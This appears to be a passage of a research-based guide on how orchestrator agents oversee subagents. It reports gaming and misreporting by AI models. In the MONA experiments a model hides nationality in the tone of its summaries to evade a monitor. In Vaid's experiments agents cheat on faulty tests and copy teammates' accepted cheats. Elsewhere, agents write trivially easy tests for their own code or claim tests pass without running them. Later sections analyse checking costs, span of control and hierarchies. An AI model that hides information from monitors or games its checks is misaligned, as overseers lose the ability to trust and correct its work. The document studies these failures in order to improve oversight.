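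With ordinary training, the model reached scores that should be impossible without knowing the nationality, and it almost never set off the monitor. It had learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary. For the same income and expenses, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and expressed doubts about an English applicant's. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply.

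The MONA version received the same rewards but didn't learn the code. Suppose a summary that passes the monitor earns one point and a correct decision earns another. Ordinary training counts both points when it scores the summary, so a coded summary is worth about 2 points and an honest one about 1.7, because the code improves the later decision. MONA counts only the summary's own point, so both are worth 1. The MONA model did about as well as any model could without knowing the nationality, and swapping nationalities made little difference.

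The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding, so this isn't quite a repeat of Baker's result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used the code. They think the model tended not to name nationalities even before training.

The method fails if the overseer's forecast depends on real outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking whether that decision was right. The model went back to coding its summaries, because a coded summary led the frozen copy to better decisions. Step labels like Math-Shepherd's have the same weakness, because they also depend on how continued runs turn out.

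MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players first took for a blunder, which training with MONA would probably never have found. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring instead. But the measured loss in performance can overstate the real one. In another of their experiments, a model wrote the tests for its own program. The version trained without MONA learned to write very easy tests and scored well on them. The MONA version scored lower, but its programs did better on proper tests that the researchers had withheld.

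MONA also doesn't stop a cheat that fits into one step, such as a program that contains the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can judge accurately. For A, that might be its plan for getting the subscriber table, which the orchestrator could approve before A makes any requests. The language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance an agent would lose over a run with hundreds of steps.

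### Copying within a run

A check can change how a team behaves without any training. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with released models whose weights stayed fixed. The experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution fails, so an agent could pass that test only by cheating. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as specified.

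Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file of everyone's previous submissions, marked "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether the code passed the visible tests. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. In later rounds, 94 percent of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

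Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent further cheating. Agents copied the same code less often when the file marked it as rejected, but most still did. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the file went on to cheat.

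None of these verdicts came from a step check. The automatic labels reflected whether the code passed the tests, Vaid planted many of them, and the reviewer judged the submitted code. So the experiments can't show whether a verifier that read trajectories would have given more protection. It probably wouldn't have helped much here, since the reviewer was already right almost every time. The rejected code stayed where other agents could read it and see how to pass a test that honest code could not.

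Warnings worked better, as long as they came early. When an unlabelled shared file included one cheater's work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the file, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid suggests accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before any work is accepted. Removing rejected work from the shared file also seems an obvious step, though Vaid hasn't tested it.

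Cheating could carry over to a later task. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, even when the second problem's file was empty, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent, respectively. Starting a new subagent therefore removed most of the influence, which is an argument for not resuming one that has seen cheating succeed.

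The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The tasks were all programming problems that no agent could solve honestly, which makes copying unusually tempting. In many frameworks, subagents don't see each other's work by default, but a shared folder lets them see it much as Vaid's file did.

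### People under observation

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) presents an economic model of an expert who wants to look competent. In the model, the client benefits from seeing the consequences of the expert's actions but can be harmed by seeing the actions themselves. Suppose a fund manager has private evidence that an unfashionable share will do well. If the client sees only the returns, the manager does best by using the evidence. If the client sees each purchase, the manager may instead buy what a competent manager would normally buy. The client then gets worse decisions and finds it harder to tell good managers from bad ones, because they all do the same thing.

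A deployed subagent has no career to protect, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly, but training can create a close equivalent. If a judge scores each of A's steps by whether it looks like what a competent agent would do, A learns to take the expected route even when it has found a better one. Farquhar's team deliberately accepts the same loss in MONA. Prat would have the client look at consequences, while MONA keeps them out of the forecast, mainly because the two make different assumptions about the outcome measure. Prat assumes the manager can't fake the returns, whereas MONA is meant for cases in which the agent might fake the outcome.

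Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested how people respond to a required minimum. One player had 120 points and could give any number of them to another, who received twice that amount. Before the transfer, the recipient could demand a minimum or leave the choice open. Most players gave less when the recipient demanded a minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the demand as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

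There is little reason to assume that a language model resents being checked. It might imitate resentment, having learned from human writing, but neither Vaid's experiments nor Baker's tested that. A minimum requirement can also lower effort by showing whoever is being checked how much is enough, which doesn't depend on feelings. Vaid's sentence about acceptance probably worked this way. Agents learned from it what the automatic check looked at, and many aimed for that and ignored the rule against cheating.

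### What to train on

Outcome tests are reasonable to train on if they cover what the user wants and the agent can't change them. The developer should keep a second set of tests out of training, as Farquhar's team did, because a model trained on the first set will eventually find its gaps. Judgments of single actions are also reasonable to train on if the overseer can assess an action in advance and doesn't base its approval on what happens afterward. For today's subagents, training on these judgments may not be worthwhile outside high-stakes work, because the subagents would lose good strategies that the overseer didn't expect.

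Developers should use the chain of thought only to detect misbehavior, and not train against it. Baker and colleagues found that mild training against it only helped, but a developer usually can't tell when the training has become too strong. The same caution probably applies to probes of a model's internal activity, because training could also teach a model to evade them.

Using a check only for detection, and not for training, takes some discipline. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find and repair flaws in the training tasks. They note that even this could slowly favour cheats the monitor misses, though they had seen no sign of it. An orchestrator's verdicts can also affect training in a more ordinary way. If a company trains its next model on runs the orchestrator accepted, and the orchestrator rejects runs with suspicious reasoning, the company is indirectly training on the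 reasoning.

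## What checking costs and how many subagents one orchestrator can watch

Checks use tokens and time, and their false alarms make agents redo correct work. The earlier calculation about a 20-step job left out both effects. When they are included, the choice between step checks and an outcome check depends heavily on how many tokens and how much time a single check takes compared with the work it inspects.

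### A run of 20 steps

The numbers in this example are invented. A subagent's run has 20 steps. Each step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, independently of the others, so about 33 percent of runs contain an error (1 − 0.98²⁰). A single error makes the result wrong. The developer can check only the finished result or check after every step. The subagent redoes whatever a check rejects and gets it right the second time.

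| | One check of the result | A check after every step |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Faults caught | 70% of flawed runs | 80% of wrong steps |
| Flawed runs that get through | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Checks per run | 1 | 20 |
| False alarms | None | 3% of sound steps |
| Runs with at least one false alarm | None | 45% |
| Steps redone in an average run | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Step checks let fewer flawed runs through, but the difference is only 2.3 percentage points and takes 20 checks to achieve. Nearly half of all runs also stop needlessly at least once, and about two thirds of the steps that the agent redoes were right the first time. Even so, the agent redoes much less work overall, because it repeats only one step after a rejection instead of all 20.

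The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions. If redone work goes wrong at the usual rate and the agent keeps trying until the check passes, 13 percent of accepted results are flawed with the final check and 8 percent with step checks, because a new run has 20 new chances to go wrong. A developer could also use two final checks instead of 20 step checks. If the two make independent mistakes, and redone work is again always right, only 3 percent of runs stay flawed (0.33 × 0.3²), which is better than step checks achieve with ten times as many checks. However, two verifiers that consult the same newspaper article won't make independent mistakes.

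### When step checks pay

Let c be the cost of one step check, F the cost of the final check, r the cost of redoing one step, R the cost of redoing the whole run, and M the harm done by a flawed result that gets through. The average cost per run, on top of doing the work once, is

step checks: 20c + 0.91r + 0.077M

final check: F + 0.23R + 0.100M

It helps to measure everything in units of the cost of doing one step. Then r is 1 and R is 20. If the final check also costs 1, step checks are cheaper when

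20c < 4.7 + 0.023M

If a missed error does no harm, checking every step is still worthwhile as long as each check takes less than about a quarter of the work of a step, because it avoids repeating whole runs. If a missed error does harm equivalent to 100 steps of work, each check can take up to about a third of a step. But if checking a step takes as much work as doing it, checking every step is worthwhile only when a missed error does harm equivalent to at least about 670 steps, or more than 30 complete runs. A wrong payment could easily do that much harm, unlike a clumsy sentence in a market brief.

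Checking only the final result compares better with checking each step if the verifier can also locate the error in a rejected run. If the agent then has to redo only the second half, and errors are harmless, a step check is worthwhile only if it uses less than about an eighth of the compute of a step. But recent models misidentify the faulty step about half the time, so developers shouldn't count on that saving.

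The same reasoning applies to any single step, and here the alternative is not checking it at all. A check pays when

p × d × (M − r) > c + (1 − p) × f × r

where p is the chance that the step is wrong, d is the share of errors the check catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. The left side is the harm avoided, less the cost of the repair. The right side is the cost of the check plus the cost of redoing sound work. With the figures from the example and a check that costs a fifth of a step, checking pays if a missed error costs more than about 15 steps. For a step that goes wrong 20 percent of the time, the threshold is only 2.4 steps. The steps in a real run differ at least that much in risk, which is a good reason not to treat them all alike.

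### What fits in one context

An orchestrator with a context window of 200,000 tokens can hold at most four trajectories of 50,000 tokens each, or 200 final reports of 1,000 tokens each. The practical numbers are lower because the window must also hold the user's request and the orchestrator's own reasoning. If the orchestrator has 20 subagents and reads all their reports, it has room for at most three of their trajectories. A larger window would fit more trajectories, but each would still take up as much room as 50 reports.

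Checking step by step can require reading far more tokens than checking once. If a 50,000-token trajectory has 20 equal steps, a verifier that reads each step alone reads 50,000 tokens in total, while one that rereads everything so far at each step reads 525,000. Providers often charge less for repeated text, so the difference in price is smaller. A summary can also be enough. In the MAS-ProVe experiments, a summary for one team used about a fourteenth as many tokens as the full history.

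A developer can get around the orchestrator's context limit by giving each subagent a separate verifier and passing only the verdicts to the orchestrator. This still costs money, because if 20 subagents produce 50,000 tokens each, the verifiers have to read a million tokens.

### Counting relationships

Writers on management call the number of people one supervisor can effectively oversee the span of control. Gulick and Urwick (1937), in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, published a calculation by V. A. Graicunas that became a standard argument for keeping it small. Graicunas pointed out that a supervisor has to deal with more than a set of individuals. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has a relationship with each of them (two), a different one with each when the other is present (two more), and he has to bear in mind what each thinks of the other (another two). The total is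 six. For n subordinates it is

n × (2ⁿ⁻¹ + n − 1)

which gives 44 for four subordinates, 100 for five and 1,080 for eight. Graicunas concluded that a supervisor of non-routine work should have at most five subordinates, and probably only four.

The formula counts every possible relationship equally, although most of those 1,080 will never take up anyone's time. Graicunas also gave an alternative count that includes each pair and each group only once, which comes to 41 for five subordinates and 283 for eight. The limit also doesn't follow from the formula, because Graicunas assumed that one supervisor can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups, which are exactly the numbers for a team of four.

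Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, complained that advocates of narrow spans of control had proposed limits of three, five and even eleven subordinates without explaining their choice. He thought the opposite advice, to keep the number of levels small, was equally plausible. He described two proposals for the same small health department. One would appoint a chief inspector and a head nurse so that fewer people reported to the health officer. The other would abolish those posts because they caused delay and repeated review. Both sound sensible, and the principle gives no way to choose between them.

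In practice, spans of control vary widely. Meier and Bohte (2003), in *Span of Control and Public Organizations*, cite Joan Woodward's study of British industrial firms. Chief executives in those firms had a median of six direct subordinates, but first-line supervisors in mass production averaged 50, and some had as many as 90. In their own study of 678 Texas school districts, Meier and Bohte found 13.8 teachers per school administrator but only 2.4 school administrators per central-office administrator.

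Graicunas made an exception to his formula for subordinates whose work doesn't overlap. The relationships between them hardly matter, so one person can supervise more of them. His example was a British general with six direct subordinates, three of whom commanded similar infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Subagents in most frameworks are also separate, because by default they never see each other's work. An orchestrator with eight such subagents has eight relationships to manage instead of the 1,080 his formula gives. The other relationships matter again if the subagents share a folder or exchange messages. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, orchestrated teams needed far more turns per task when the subagents could also message each other.

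The subagents in the market brief don't message each other, but B and C both depend on A's file. A team of three can therefore be harder to supervise than 30 agents that each look up one operator.

### Losses through layers

If an orchestrator has more subagents than it can manage, it can add a layer of managers, but this takes many managers if each oversees only a few subagents. Meier and Bohte calculate that an organization with 600 production workers needs 202 supervisors if each oversees four people, but only 150 supervisors and one fewer level if each oversees five.

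Layers also lose information. The economist Oliver Williamson built a model of this in 1967, which Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains. Suppose each superior has s subordinates, there are n levels including the top, and a subordinate carries out a share a of what the superior intended. The bottom level then has sⁿ⁻¹ workers, but their useful output is only

(a × s)ⁿ⁻¹

If each manager has five subordinates and 90 percent of the work is kept from one level to the next, three levels give 25 workers who do the work of about 20, and five levels give 625 who do the work of 410. The firm pays all 625, so beyond some point another level costs more than it adds. If nothing were lost between levels, this model would set no limit to the size of the firm.

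Williamson took the idea partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of them at length. In one experiment, 18 people in turn redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's version, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat. People who passed on stories often believed they had kept everything important. Williamson stressed that these losses occur even when everyone wants the same thing, so his model fits subagents better than most economic theories of supervision do. A subagent that summarizes its own subagents' summaries could turn "a newspaper reports" into "the regulator reports" without intending to mislead.

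Software can avoid some of the loss. An agent can pass on a file unchanged, which Bartlett's volunteers couldn't do with a drawing. A calculation by Krishnamaneni shows how much depends on what the middle layer reports. Nine simulated workers vote on a yes-or-no question, under the same conditions as in the earlier example. If the top agent counts the votes itself, it is wrong in 11.57 percent of cases. If three team leads each report only which side won in their group of three, the error rate rises to 12.42 percent. Two groups may each vote yes by two to one while the third votes no unanimously, so two of the three leads report a yes although only four of the nine workers voted for it. If the leads report the number of yes votes instead, the error rate falls back to 11.57 percent, and the top agent still reads only three messages rather than nine.

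With a wider span, the message passes through fewer levels, but each supervisor has less time for each subordinate. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn conclude that the better choice depends on which of these two losses is larger. In an extended version of his model, Williamson found that bigger firms should have more levels and narrower spans, but Mookherjee notes that this result seems to depend on the formula Williamson chose for the loss.

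Mookherjee also describes a model by Calvo and Wellisz (1978) in which an owner has a fixed amount of time for monitoring. The more workers the owner hires, the less likely each is to be watched, and the less they work. Subagents in a larger team are also less likely to be checked, but they don't slow down when nobody is looking. The orchestrator therefore misses more faults as the team grows, but the quality of each subagent's work doesn't collapse.

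In *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979), Keren and Levhari look for the hierarchy that minimises the combined cost of managers' wages and delays in decisions. They find that spans should widen towards the bottom. One likely reason is that most managers are there, so widening those spans saves the most wages. The more speed matters relative to wages, the more equal the best spans become, and they are identical when only delay matters. They see some support for this in businesses, which tend to widen their spans towards the bottom, and armies, which keep them more uniform. The equivalent for agents would be a top orchestrator with a few managers, each with many subagents, unless speed matters much more than the cost of tokens. However, the model covers the cost and speed of decisions, not how many faults supervisors catch.

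### What happens as teams of agents grow

Experiments on agents don't point to a number like Graicunas's four. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds, such as downloading sets of files, finding the cause of a software failure and writing a survey from several papers. The orchestrator had no tools and had to leave the tasks to subagents.

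Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well each orchestrator arranged the work. A poor arrangement leaves subagents waiting for each other or repeating the same job. Higher spending generally went with better results on mathematics and file downloads, but not on five of the other kinds of task.

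A judge model also scored how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining got the lowest scores overall, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. This suggests that an orchestrator may struggle well before its context is full, because 200 short reports can fit in the window and still be more than the model can reconcile. It also suggests that checking outcomes by reading reports may be less reliable, since an orchestrator is most likely to notice contradictions between subagents when combining their work. The models tested are older than today's best, so current orchestrators may do better.

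Gao and colleagues then gave orchestrators notes drawn from earlier runs. With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, scores on four kinds of task rose by 0.3 to 6.5 points. The most useful notes described what each subagent model had been good and bad at, and leaving them out lowered scores by 2.5 points on average. An orchestrator could probably use the same notes to decide whose work to check, but the experiment used them to assign work.

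Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the main version of the game, and the drop was steep for the older models. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of it merged.

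Anthropic also tried three sets of instructions. One told the agents to form teams and work together, another specified which teams to form, and the third named one agent CEO and told the others to take assignments from it. The choice made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. This suggests that hierarchy by itself doesn't help much, but it is weak evidence about orchestrators that test what they receive, because naming an agent CEO doesn't give it better tests or more time to read code.

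One checker can serve many agents when their work is separate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A single arbiter agent then decided which submissions were valid and new. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities. A flaw missed by one agent didn't spoil the others' work, so the arbiter could judge each finding separately. This is close to Graicunas's exception, and the arbiter's span was about nine times his maximum.

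### Checking only some of the work

If steps differ in risk, a cheap program can pick out the ones that deserve an expensive look. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, tests a verifier called SupervisorAgent that works this way. A simple filter, which doesn't use a language model, watches for three things:

- an explicit error, such as a failed tool call;
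- repetitive behaviour, such as paging through a blog one screen at a time;
- a very long tool response, such as the raw code of a web page.

The filter calls SupervisorAgent, a language model, only when it finds one of these. SupervisorAgent sees the overall task, the agent's own task, its recent actions and a summary of its latest step. For suspected inefficiency, it also sees what all the other agents have done. It can let the agent continue, add a hint, replace the tool response with a corrected or shorter version, or send another agent to verify a fact. It has the option to let the agent continue because repetition is sometimes the right way to do a job.

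The researchers added this to Smolagent, a multi-agent system running on GPT-4.1, and tested it on GAIA questions. Average use fell 29.68 percent, from about 528,000 to 371,000 tokens per question, and the share of correct answers stayed at 50.91 percent. With the addition, Smolagent solved two more of the 26 hardest questions and two fewer of the 86 in the middle group.

Selective checking can thus use fewer tokens than no checking, if it prevents enough wasted work. But part of the reduction comes from shortening long web pages, which isn't really checking, and Smolagent was unusually wasteful to begin with. AWorld, another system in the comparison, answered 60 percent of the questions correctly using about 128,000 tokens per question. The experiment compared SupervisorAgent with no supervision, so it doesn't show how many faults a verifier would have caught by reading every step.

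In the market brief, the filter would probably have called SupervisorAgent at subagent A's first error page, which was a good time to step in. It would have been less useful later, when A copied the newspaper's figures into the file, because no tool failed, nothing was repeated and the response was short. To catch that, the filter would need a rule about the task itself, such as an alert whenever data come from a site other than the regulator's.

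An orchestrator that gives several subagents the same question can use their disagreement to decide which answers to check. Krishnamaneni calculates when this works, using the same nine simulated votes. One calculation assumes that misleading evidence makes each subagent wrong 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and that the verifier is rarely wrong. Checking only the 5-to-4 and 6-to-3 votes, about 26 percent of cases, then gives a final error rate of 7.93 percent, compared with 9.06 percent for checking the same number of cases at random.

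Most of that advantage comes from the closest votes. By Krishnamaneni's formula, the majority is wrong 26 percent of the time in a 5 to 4 vote, about 11 percent of the time in a 6 to 3 vote, and 10 percent of the time when all nine agree.

If misleading evidence is more persuasive, checks help most on unanimous votes instead of close ones. When it makes each worker wrong 90 percent of the time, all nine agree in about 39 percent of the misleading cases but only 13 percent of the ordinary ones. A unanimous vote therefore makes it more likely that the evidence is misleading, and a unanimous verdict is wrong 24 percent of the time. Checking close votes first leaves 9.98 percent of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.41 percent for random checks and 6.73 percent for checking unanimous votes first.

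| How often misleading evidence fools each worker | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the gain is largest |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

An orchestrator won't know in advance which row applies. Krishnamaneni suggests checking a sample of cases at every level of agreement against trusted answers, and recording which sources the subagents shared. If nine subagents all cite the same newspaper article, their agreement is little more evidence than one subagent's answer.

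Checking less can even improve the results when the verifier is poor. If misleading evidence always fools the verifier too, checking every case is slightly worse than checking none, as in the earlier example. But checking only the 5 to 4 votes lowers the error rate from 11.57 to 10.39 percent. The verifier then has fewer chances to overrule a correct majority.

### When output outruns review

A person usually has to approve an orchestrator's work, and people can't copy themselves as agents can. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) compares the rate at which agents produce decisions that need approval, G, with the rate at which a person can understand them, H. When G is no larger than H, approval means that someone has understood the decision. When G is far above H, the person still approves decisions but has no time to understand them, which the paper calls "ritual review".

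Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to understand a change to a program, so they can review 24 in an eight-hour day. If an orchestrator's subagents produce 240 changes a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each. The company records each approval but not what the reviewer read, so its records look the same either way.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automatic tests, as most organizations would, makes the problem worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the green ticks instead of the code. The ticks may mean very little. They describe an orchestrator that treats a job as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed twice that it has finished, none of which shows that the program works. Another check looks for the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report, which the agent can write without running any tests.

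In their view, an organization has three options. It can slow the agents down until people can keep up, make someone responsible for a whole batch or system instead of each decision, or accept liability for a system that acts on its own authority. They limit the argument to irreversible decisions and those where mistakes are expensive, such as payments and software releases.

Romanchuk and Bondar's argument is conceptual, and they don't test it on real reviewers. The basic arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim about automatic tests is less certain. If a test suite reliably clears 200 of the 240 changes, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each of the other 40. Only a study of reviewers could show whether they would use the time that way or glance at all 240. A good test also improves the software even if nobody can say who is responsible for it.

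An orchestrator has a milder form of the same problem. It can raise H by handing review to more verifiers, which uses more compute, whereas a company can't quickly double its senior engineers. But if the orchestrator keeps launching subagents faster than it can open their files, it will accept work based on final reports, as the reviewer did. A developer could prevent this by blocking new subagents whenever the number of unreviewed results reaches a set limit.

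### Doing the work without subagents

An orchestrator has no subagent to supervise when it does a job itself. Anthropic notes that for agents, passing on context takes about as much effort as acting on it. A person can explain a month-long job in one meeting, but an agent may need as many tokens to brief a subagent as to finish a short job itself. Delegation therefore makes most sense for work that is long compared with its instructions, or that several subagents can do at the same time. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, a single agent solved about as many tasks as an orchestrated team, in roughly a quarter of the turns.

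*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements using small Qwen3 models. The main agent either used a web search, a program runner and a file reader directly or delegated each of these to a subagent. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 8-billion-parameter model, with and without written reasoning by the main agent.

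| Test | Direct, no reasoning | Subagents, no reasoning | Direct, with reasoning | Subagents, with reasoning |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GAIA (using tools) | 15.2 | 12.7 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 39.9 | 42.4 | 45.5 | 58.6 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 55.0 |
| MuSiQue (linked facts) | 10.5 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 14.0 |

Subagents made little difference when the main agent didn't reason before acting. When it did, they helped a lot on science and mathematics but only slightly on the two tests that depend most on finding information. The main agent also delegated less when it reasoned, making an average of 1.1 tool calls per question instead of 2.7. Much of the skill in delegating therefore seems to be recognizing which work the main agent should keep.

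The version with subagents also used fewer tokens. With reasoning switched on, the single agent used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the team stayed below 12,000. But only the team had a shared memory, which replaced the full history with a short summary at each turn. Żywot and colleagues attribute the reduction to that memory, so a single agent with the same memory might use just as few tokens.

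Developers who do delegate may get more from a better orchestrator than from better subagents. With reasoning switched on, the 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0 percent on GAIA when its subagents had 1.7 billion parameters and 23.6 percent when they were nearly 20 times that size. These models are far weaker than the ones most companies would use today, and the result may not hold when a subagent works alone for hours.

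In the market brief, B's job was to compute growth rates from a table, which takes a few lines of code. The orchestrator could have done that itself. It would then have had one fewer report to judge and would have had to open A's file.
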